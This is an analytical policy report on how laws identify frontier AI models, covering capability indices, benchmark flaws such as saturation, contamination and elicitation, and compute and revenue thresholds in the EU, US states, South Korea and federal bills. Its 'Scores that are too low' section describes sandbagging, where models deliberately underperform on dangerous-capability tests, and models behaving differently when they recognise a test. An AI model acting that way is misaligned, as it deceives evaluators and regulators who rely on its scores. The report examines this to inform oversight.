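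Epoch AI also reports how uncertain each score is. GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 158.6 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro raised it to 161.7 in April, but their ranges overlap (156.1–161.2 and 159.0–164.9). A new statistical method gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. For GPT-6 Astra, this probability is 72% against Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% against Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator could require, for example, a 90% probability that a model exceeds the cut-off, which would handle borderline cases better than the JRC's single number.

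Scores can also change after a model's release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, three points less than the November figure. Epoch AI's change of method moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so new test results may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results. This is harmless in a research index, but a law would have to specify which date's score counts. Otherwise, a provider could acquire legal duties because someone had tested a different model.

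The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, and that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI treats a ten-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* disputes this for the index, as it does for other measures. The objection would undermine a rule such as "within ten points of the leader", but not a cut-off set at a reference model's score.

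Like the JRC score, the index describes a model with one number, so a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its field. General-purpose models also vary in ability between fields. Lee found that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. A regulator worried about cyberattacks may care more about the software engineering comparison. Epoch AI calculates a separate index for cyber capabilities, using many tests that the general index leaves out.

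## Why benchmark results can mislead a regulator

The JRC score and Epoch AI's index both start from benchmark results, and no way of combining the results can make up for faults in them. A test may measure the wrong ability, or its questions may have been in the model's training data. A legal cut-off also gives some developers a reason to score badly.

### Construct validity

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence of the ability its makers wanted to measure. Researchers use GSM8K, for example, a set of school mathematics problems, to test reasoning. A model has to understand the text, work out the steps and do the arithmetic to solve each problem, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the text or an arithmetic error rather than poor reasoning.

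In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers handle this problem. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, used a language model to discard unsuitable ones, and had 29 experts review the rest. This left 445 papers, each with a new or substantially changed benchmark.

Of these papers, 78.2% define what the benchmark is supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions are contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely accepted definition of what they measure. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) give evidence that the benchmark is valid, and only 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks.

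These shares are rough. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the two reviewers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review. Still, the 16% share would remain a minority even if the error were large.

The lack of statistics matters at a cut-off. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and the JRC's illustrative screening requires a score of 40%. For a model that would answer 40% of all such questions correctly, the standard error is

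√(0.4 × 0.6 / 198) ≈ 3.5 percentage points,

so its score on a particular set of 198 would usually fall between 33% and 47%. GPT-4o (43.9%) and Llama 3.1 405B (35.9%) are both in this range, but GPT-4o passes the screening and Llama fails. Averaging three runs, as the JRC study proposes, evens out variation in a model's answers but not luck in the choice of questions.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), written by JRC researchers in their own name, reviews about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. One study found that software that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays was mostly recognising chest drains, the tubes used to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20% when researchers removed the images that showed drains. Professional exams have a similar weakness as tests of language models, because they reward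 recalling facts, which is easy for a model but only a small part of a lawyer's or doctor's job.

Eriksson and colleagues also warn regulators not to judge benchmarks by citation counts, since a test can become standard merely because it appeared alongside a successful model. The JRC proposal for a combined score suggests treating more than 100 citations as a simple sign that a benchmark is generally accepted, though it acknowledges that such indicators can be arbitrary. HumanEval, the most-cited test on its list, is also the one it considered most likely to be saturated.

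### How quickly the tests wore out

In February 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues judged GPQA-diamond "clearly not saturated". Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored above 90%, so within nine months the test had lost most of its value for comparing the best models. By 1 September 2026, the three best models scored 95.5%, 95.2% and 94.7%, according to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models. The gap between first and third place is about one and a half questions, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

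The other tests in the JRC proposal are not much better. On MATH 500, which draws on the same collection as MATH-level-5 but includes easier problems, the top three scores in January 2026 were between 96.0% and 96.4%, according to Vals AI's *MATH 500*. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions meant to stay difficult for years, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

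Under the JRC's rule, however, GPQA-diamond is not saturated, because the top three models are more than one point below 100%. They may never get that close, since some of the official answers are probably wrong. The JRC study would let the regulator lower the maximum for this reason, but the regulator would first have to know how many questions are faulty.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, avoid this difficulty by comparing the best models with each other:

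R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the difference between the top five models' scores is small compared with the expected error. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high saturation. Tests with more questions tended to be less saturated. Saturation was only somewhat less common among newer benchmarks, affecting 42.9% of those less than two years old, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old.

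For GPQA-diamond, the Vals AI scores of 95.45% for first place and 93.94% for fifth give a saturation index of 0.97, which is very high. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so it treats 198 questions as about 14. Akhtar and colleagues do this to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. With all 198 questions, the index falls to 0.64, which is only moderate. When they made the same change across their benchmarks, just 18% stayed in the same category, although the order hardly changed. The count of 29 is therefore less reliable than the finding that some tests are much more saturated than others.

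*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a saturated benchmark can still work as a coarse filter. GPQA-diamond easily separates a model that scores 50% from one that scores 90%. It is much less useful for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models, the group that Erben and colleagues want the EU's upper tier to cover. In the Vals AI ranking, the tenth and twentieth models are 1.5 points apart, a difference of three questions.

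A benchmark can also saturate because models have mastered the ability it tests. The test then no longer identifies the most advanced models, but the ability has become common, and so has any danger that comes with it.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on text from the internet, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has memorised them scores higher than it would on unfamiliar questions of similar difficulty. This problem is called contamination, and it can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat.

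One way to detect whether a model saw test questions during training is to compare its results on questions from before and after the end of its training data. Eriksson and colleagues describe this test for GPT-4 on Codeforces, a website for programming competitions. The model regularly solved problems classed as easy that were published before 5 September 2021, but it solved none of the later ones. Testers can also write new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K. A third method is to put a unique string of characters in the test files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the files.

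These checks give no standard correction, because the effect of leaked test data on a score depends on the model and the test. For GPT-4 on Codeforces, it accounted for the entire score. Developers are best placed to look for leaks but seldom publish the results. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only 9 of 30 models came with a report on the overlap between training and test data.

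Developers can also fit their methods to a popular test without training on its questions. If they keep the techniques that raise scores on it and drop the others, their models gradually become better at that test than at similar work. Bean and colleagues compare this to reusing the same practice exam too often.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives growing contamination as a reason for abandoning the test, which OpenAI had published in August 2024, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later reported that the best models' success rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. Those scores alone do not show how much of the gain was real progress.

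If the law sets a cut-off score, contamination can put a weak model in the upper tier, and its provider would then have to argue that the model had only memorised the answers. The JRC proposal increases this risk by requiring tests to be public so that companies can check their own models.

### One model, several scores

A model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get its best performance. Many recent models can answer either directly or after long reasoning. The table shows Vals AI's GPQA-diamond results for seven models in both modes.

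| Model | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 85.4% | 62.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.3% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.3% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0% | 69.4% |

If the cut-off were 73.2%, OpenAI's o1 score on the same test, five of the seven models would be above it in one mode and below it in the other. Gemini did worse with extended reasoning, but its output was about the same length in both modes, so the difference may be due to chance.

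Grok 4 Fast's 23-point difference would change its combined JRC score by 0.76, more than the gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Under the JRC's draft instructions, testers should have the model reason step by step, without giving it sample answers. The instructions do not specify which mode to use or how much text the model may write. A limit on text ruined DeepSeek-R1's results in the study's table.

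Even the reference model's score depends on who tests it. GPT-4o scores 43.9% on GPQA-diamond in the JRC table, while Vals AI got 50.3% for one version and 53.8% for another. Using either Vals AI figure in the JRC formula raises the cut-off from 0.99 to at least 1.2, which excludes Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, at 1.11. A regulator therefore can't combine results from different testers, even if each one was careful.

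The problem is greater when models use tools. According to Epoch AI, the software around a model affects its score on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's own ability does. Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every model the same basic tools for running commands and editing code. They don't ask for the best possible set-up, because they only want to compare models with each other.

That suits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities if better tools would help all models about equally. It is less useful for judging danger, because a criminal group can build better tools or try a task a hundred times. Scores can also depend on how much is spent on computation. OpenAI reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on it for a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, whereas the JRC's rule of thumb allows $1,000 per benchmark.

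### Scores that are too low

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, that the tester failed to bring it out, or that the developer or the model deliberately hid it, a practice researchers call sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their normal scores on harmless subjects. Developers could also train a model to reach a particular score.

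Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is hard to detect from benchmark results alone. A strong model that sandbags on questions about pathogens can still score normally on other tests, so its results can look the same as those of a model that lacks that knowledge.

Eriksson and colleagues also mention evidence that models sometimes appear to share ethical or safety goals when they do not. If a model can recognise a test and behaves differently outside it, its score describes only its behaviour during the test. This is a bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave than for tests of knowledge, because a model cannot fake a correct answer to a hard question it has never seen.

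### General ability and danger

Even an accurate capability score may not show how dangerous a model is. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another JRC study, Vanschoren (2025) points out that a model can rank below the leaders on general tests and still be able to help with a cyberattack. A leading model, however, may reliably refuse such requests.

Vanschoren therefore recommends adding safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour directly. AILuminate, for example, measures how well a model resists prompts designed to produce dangerous or illegal answers across 12 kinds of hazard. Many models fail more than 10% of the time. A survey found 144 safety datasets, but many cover only one narrow behaviour, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tests for large-scale manipulation and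 loss of human control are at an early stage.

Some safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Eriksson and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many popular safety tests correlate strongly with general capability. A company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". One of the tests was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Vanschoren lists the same test as relevant to manipulation. A regulator who relied on it would partly be measuring capability, and the most capable models would tend to look the safest.

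Psychologists use two comparisons to check that a test measures the property it is meant to measure. The test should agree with other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and should not agree too closely with tests of different properties (discriminant validity). Ren and colleagues' result is a failure of discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both comparisons to 56 AI benchmarks. The problem extends beyond EU law, because developing and using safety benchmarks has been the most common response to AI risks, according to *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026).

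For loss of control, Vanschoren suggests METR's time horizon, which has a similar limitation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. It has doubled about every seven months since 2019. An agent that can work alone for longer is probably harder to supervise, so the time horizon is relevant, but it doesn't measure whether the agent would resist supervision.

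The study proposes a "dual-trigger" system, in which regulators consider both general capability and harmful tendencies. To save money, all models would first take cheap capability tests, along with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only those that reached a minimum score, raised concerns in these checks or were intended for high-risk uses would go on to the full safety tests. But the first stage could miss a model that was mediocre overall but good at biology, and such models are the study's main justification for safety tests. The Act also limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, so harmful tendencies alone might not be enough to put a model in the upper tier.

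### When a score has legal consequences

Most of what researchers know about benchmarks comes from a time when developers wanted high scores. Good results attract customers and investors, and companies can choose which ones to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) observes, for instance, that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or MATH-500. Saturation is one likely reason, but developers may also omit a test because it is expensive or the result does not suit their marketing.

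A developer whose model scores just above a legal cut-off has a reason to want a lower official score. It may still advertise a higher score from a more elaborate test set-up, and both scores can be accurate.

The JRC proposal forbids training on test questions, but a company could go further and remove everything that resembles them from its training data. This is good practice against contamination, but it also lowers the score. It would be hard to condemn, because a regulator could hardly tell whether the company wanted to prevent contamination or to make its model look less capable.

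A cut-off based on past results may therefore stop working once it becomes law. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. Marketing gives developers a reason to raise their scores and regulation gives them a reason to lower them, but these incentives will not neatly cancel out, because the incentive to lower scores is strongest for models near the cut-off. On safety benchmarks, a good result helps with both customers and regulators, so developers have a strong incentive to aim for one. AILuminate keeps some of its prompts private to make it harder to tune models to the test.

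### What stable rankings, hidden questions and reruns can fix

Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that models tend to rank in a similar order on different tests. They cite research on image recognition, in which models kept the same ranking on a deliberately different set of pictures, and an analysis of language models in which three components explained 97% of the variation in benchmark results. This is a good answer to the worry that one badly designed test could decide a model's status, but it does not address faults that affect many tests at once, such as training data that contains several popular benchmarks.

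Hidden questions deal with contamination more directly, since a model can't memorise questions its developer has never had. They also make it harder to train a model to fail particular questions. But they may do little to prevent saturation, as the four private benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample were about as saturated as the 56 public ones. Four is a small number, but the result is plausible because models can get better at a type of question without seeing the exact wording. Secrecy also creates a legal problem, because a company can't check its own model in advance or challenge a faulty question. The regulator could reduce this problem by publishing old questions whenever it replaces them.

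If the regulator runs the tests itself, it can catch false reports and careless testing, and it can test all models the same way. Epoch AI already does outside checks of this kind, comparing developers' published GPQA-diamond scores with the results of its own runs.

The JRC's version of this safeguard has a gap, though, because the regulator has to use the methods the developer claims to have used. In tests with tools, where the instructions leave more freedom, a developer could openly use a weak set-up, and a rerun would produce the same low score. Reruns also can't reveal an ability the developer has trained the model not to show, unless the regulator is better at eliciting it than the developer expected.

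A high score on hidden questions is strong evidence that a model has the ability tested, whatever its developer wanted, but a low score has too many possible causes to show that the ability is missing. The JRC's screening nevertheless exempts models from further tests based on a low score.

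## Which models and companies other laws cover

The main AI safety laws outside the EU define the models they cover first by training compute, and none uses a benchmark score for this. The compute threshold is usually 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. American state laws also apply a revenue test to the developer, so the heaviest duties depend partly on the company's size.

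### The two figures in the American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 targeted "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly by capability. These were models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well on tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or evading human control.

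There was no agreed test for these abilities, so the order told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and supplied figures to use in the meantime. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

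The order did not explain why its threshold for biology models was a thousand times lower, but it was probably because those models are specialized. A language model is trained mostly on text unrelated to biology, while a protein model is trained only on proteins, so the protein model can become very good at biology with far less compute. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP. That is ten times the order's biology threshold but only a hundredth of its general one, so a single threshold of 10^26 would not have covered it.

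The European Commission later chose 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose, whereas the American order had used it to mark the point at which a narrow model might be dangerous.

The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The laws of California, New York and South Korea do not include the biology figure, so a biology model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside all three. It is also outside the EU's upper tier if it can do only biology.

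### California's SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. After that dispute, state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

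SB 53 kept the compute figure despite Newsom's objection. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Because the law counts integer operations, a developer can't stay below the threshold by training with integer arithmetic instead of floating-point.

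California's total includes compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Unlike Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate training data could therefore report a lower total to California than to the EU for the same model.

A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a frontier developer only if it uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself. This threshold is much higher than the one set by the Commission's one-third rule, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B.

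All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model and must report serious safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The revenue figure includes affiliates, so a company can't avoid this duty by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

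California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider the thresholds in other laws, how simple the test is, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to change the figure.

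### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute. It also covered a model distilled from such a model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation rule was meant to close the distillation gap that Pistillo and Villalobos had described.

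Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul moved New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law and replaced its $100 million cost test with a revenue test. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

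Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, which takes effect at the same time. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because they share three main duties: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes furthest because it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The cost of an audit makes a state's threshold between large and small companies more important.

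### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds two conditions. The system must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. Developers of these systems must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and have a process for handling safety incidents.

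*The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that Korean officials acknowledged no model in the world yet met the criteria. Yet Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, released almost a year earlier. Either the officials did not rely on outside estimates or they thought Grok-3 failed one of the other conditions. The second condition requires a judgment about risk, but the decree provides no test for it.

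Korea does use company size for a different duty, which is that some foreign AI companies must have a representative in the country. The duty applies to companies with annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea. These tests identify companies that matter to the Korean market, regardless of how much compute they use.

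### The triggers side by side

The table includes the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, because it builds on the state laws.

| Law or bill | Compute figure | What counts | Company test | Who may change the figure | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Operations used in training | None | Secretary of Commerce | October 2023 to January 2025 |
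| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Training and later modifications | Over $500 million annual revenue, for heavier duties | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | As in California | Over $500 million annual revenue | Legislature | 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus two other conditions | Cumulative training compute | None for the safety duties | Government, by decree | 22 January 2026 |
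| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 | As in California | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years, for heavier duties | Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only | Not enacted |

Compute thresholds have a different legal effect in each place. In the EU, exceeding the threshold is usually enough to put a general-purpose model in the upper tier, but the Commission can also designate a model below it. In California, the threshold alone determines whether a foundation model is a frontier model, and there is no procedure for exceptions. In Korea, a model must exceed the threshold and also meet other conditions. Only the EU can therefore cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, so an error in the threshold is more serious elsewhere.

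### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models. The law could identify these companies by their total annual spending on AI research and development, with a threshold of, for example, $1 billion. Their main precedent is financial regulation, in which regulators supervise the overall conduct of banks and insurers.

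They argue that compute figures go out of date, as reasoning models showed, and that many risks arise from how a company behaves. For example, a company may protect its models poorly against theft, or use a powerful model internally for months before releasing anything. A law that applies when a model goes on sale can miss both problems.

A spending test also removes most disputes about how to count compute. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether a model's total includes the compute used for synthetic data, an unreleased teacher model, reasoning training or failed experiments, because the company paid for the chips in every case. If a company trains continuously, the regulator doesn't have to decide when one model ends and the next begins.

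If a company with billions of dollars in revenue trained all its models with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP, none of them would be a frontier model in California. The company would not have to publish a transparency report before releasing them, although a company-based rule would still cover it.

But a small company can build a strong model. DeepSeek estimated that renting the chips to train V3 would cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes research, salaries and the price of buying the chips, so the company's total spending was far higher, but it may still have been well under $1 billion a year. The test also doesn't cover a company that removes the safeguards from a powerful open model, which costs very little.

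A spending test alone would cover some large companies that never train a general-purpose model, such as a carmaker that spends billions on self-driving software. Regulators would also have to decide which salaries and data centres count as AI spending, and a foreign company may not publish its accounts. Auditors can check spending more easily than FLOP because companies already keep financial records, but companies would still have some room to manipulate the figures.

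Supporters of a model-based trigger can reply that a model's behavior harms people whoever made it. A start-up with little revenue can release the parameters of a dangerous model, and nobody can then withdraw them. Many duties also require a list of the models they apply to. A company with forty models can't run months of safety tests on all of them, so even a company-based law has to specify which ones to test.

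Compute also already works as a rough test of wealth, as Heim and Koessler pointed out. Suppose that a developer rents H100 chips for $2 an hour and achieves 40% utilisation. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7.0 × 10^7.

A training run at 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and one at the EU's threshold costs about $14 million. Many small companies can raise $14 million but few can pay $140 million, so the argument that a compute threshold spares small firms is stronger at 10^26. The argument gets weaker as chips become cheaper.

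The two approaches suit different duties. Protecting a company's computers, handling staff complaints and supervising internal use of AI involve the whole organisation, while a dangerous-capability test is run on a particular model. California combines the approaches, but its heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds. A start-up with no revenue doesn't have to publish a safety framework even if it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, and neither does a high-revenue company whose models all stay below that figure.

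### The federal proposals of late 2026

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating advanced AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to check the same model against several definitions.

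The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. That draft excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as a separate bill in July. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) dropped the revenue test for ordinary frontier developers and created two tiers above them.

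A large frontier developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Very large developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

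The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted to spare small firms by tying coverage to AI research spending, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic has also proposed exempting start-ups and very small companies, based on annual revenue or total research spending.

The bill and California's revenue test each cover some companies that the other misses. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI over three years would be large under the bill but not in California. One with $600 million in annual revenue and $500 million in AI spending over three years would be large only in California. Because the bill requires both revenue and spending, a start-up that raises $5 billion, spends it all on training and sells nothing would not be large under either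 law, even if its model were among the most capable in the world.

The bill's definition of AI spending includes security and evaluation, so a company that spends more on safety reaches the tier slightly sooner. The definition applies whether a company books a cost as an expense or an investment, so a company can't avoid the tier by switching between the two.

The July text lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. The review would have to take better algorithms into account, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If dangerous models became common at 10^25 FLOP, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

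Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support. The July text does not use capability tests to decide which models it covers. A developer whose compute and spending bring it under the law would have to choose its own risk thresholds and test whether its models exceed them.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The definition is especially important here because it would determine which developers need permission to release their models. Like the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations for testing.

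Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the most demanding of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and draft text on 2 December. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The outline's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes the target as frontier AI and says the law will adapt as technology changes, but gives no threshold.

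Neither that announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions a capability test that would decide coverage under the MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts. In their account, tests determine what happens to a covered model, such as whether it may be released. Heim and Koessler recommended this order, starting with compute because it is cheaper to measure and testing afterward.

Measuring capability would matter more under the SAFE AI Act than under any current law. The Act would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. A limit on inputs could use compute, but a limit on the growth of capabilities would need a scale with equal steps, and it is disputed whether any existing index has one.

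Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall almost fivefold in that time. A model trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then match one that needed 10^26 FLOP on the day of enactment, but a threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would not cover it.

### Why 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in America

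The EU and American thresholds both date from the last three months of 2023, when officials in both places were looking at the same few models. GPT-4, the best known, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. The EU's threshold is about half that, so it covered the leading model of the day. The American threshold is almost five times as high as GPT-4's total, so it covered no existing models and would apply only to the next generation. No experiment had found that serious danger begins at either threshold.

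If the compute of leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold difference amounts to about 18 months of growth. The two governments could have agreed about the risks and still chosen different figures, because one wanted to regulate at once and the other wanted early warning.

The duties don't explain the difference either. Heim and Koessler's reasoning implies that a law with heavy duties should have a higher threshold than one that mostly requires information. But the EU has the lower threshold and requires testing, risk reduction and security, whereas the American order mainly required reports. The EU's lower figure makes more sense given that a provider can try to rebut the presumption.

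Later texts also use 10^26, but this is weak evidence that the figure is right, because their drafters borrowed from earlier texts. California's definition repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and the FRONTIER Act's July text copies California's list of what counts almost word for word. California's yearly review must also consider the thresholds in other laws, so a figure can gain support simply because other legislators have used it.

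All these thresholds are also powers of ten. According to scaling laws, a model's errors fall gradually as compute grows, with no jump at 10^25 or 10^26, and a threshold based on measured danger would probably not be a round number. Legislators can use estimates of training compute to see roughly how many models and companies a threshold will cover and what a training run of that size costs. They chose between 10^25 and 10^26 according to how many developers they wanted to regulate and how soon.

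## How national safety institutes judge capability

Most of the government institutes that test AI models have no role in deciding which models the law covers. They advise their governments and publish some of their results, but finding that a model is dangerous does not create a legal duty for the company that made it. Their methods still matter to regulators because the institutes have more practice than any enforcement agency in measuring what the strongest models can do.

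### Who can demand access to a model

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside government. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of the center's evaluations appeared under the name CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it works through voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards.

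ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, though it released draft guidance later in November. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that political influence might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry.

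The EU's AI Office is the main exception. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a company just for refusing to supply information. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based.

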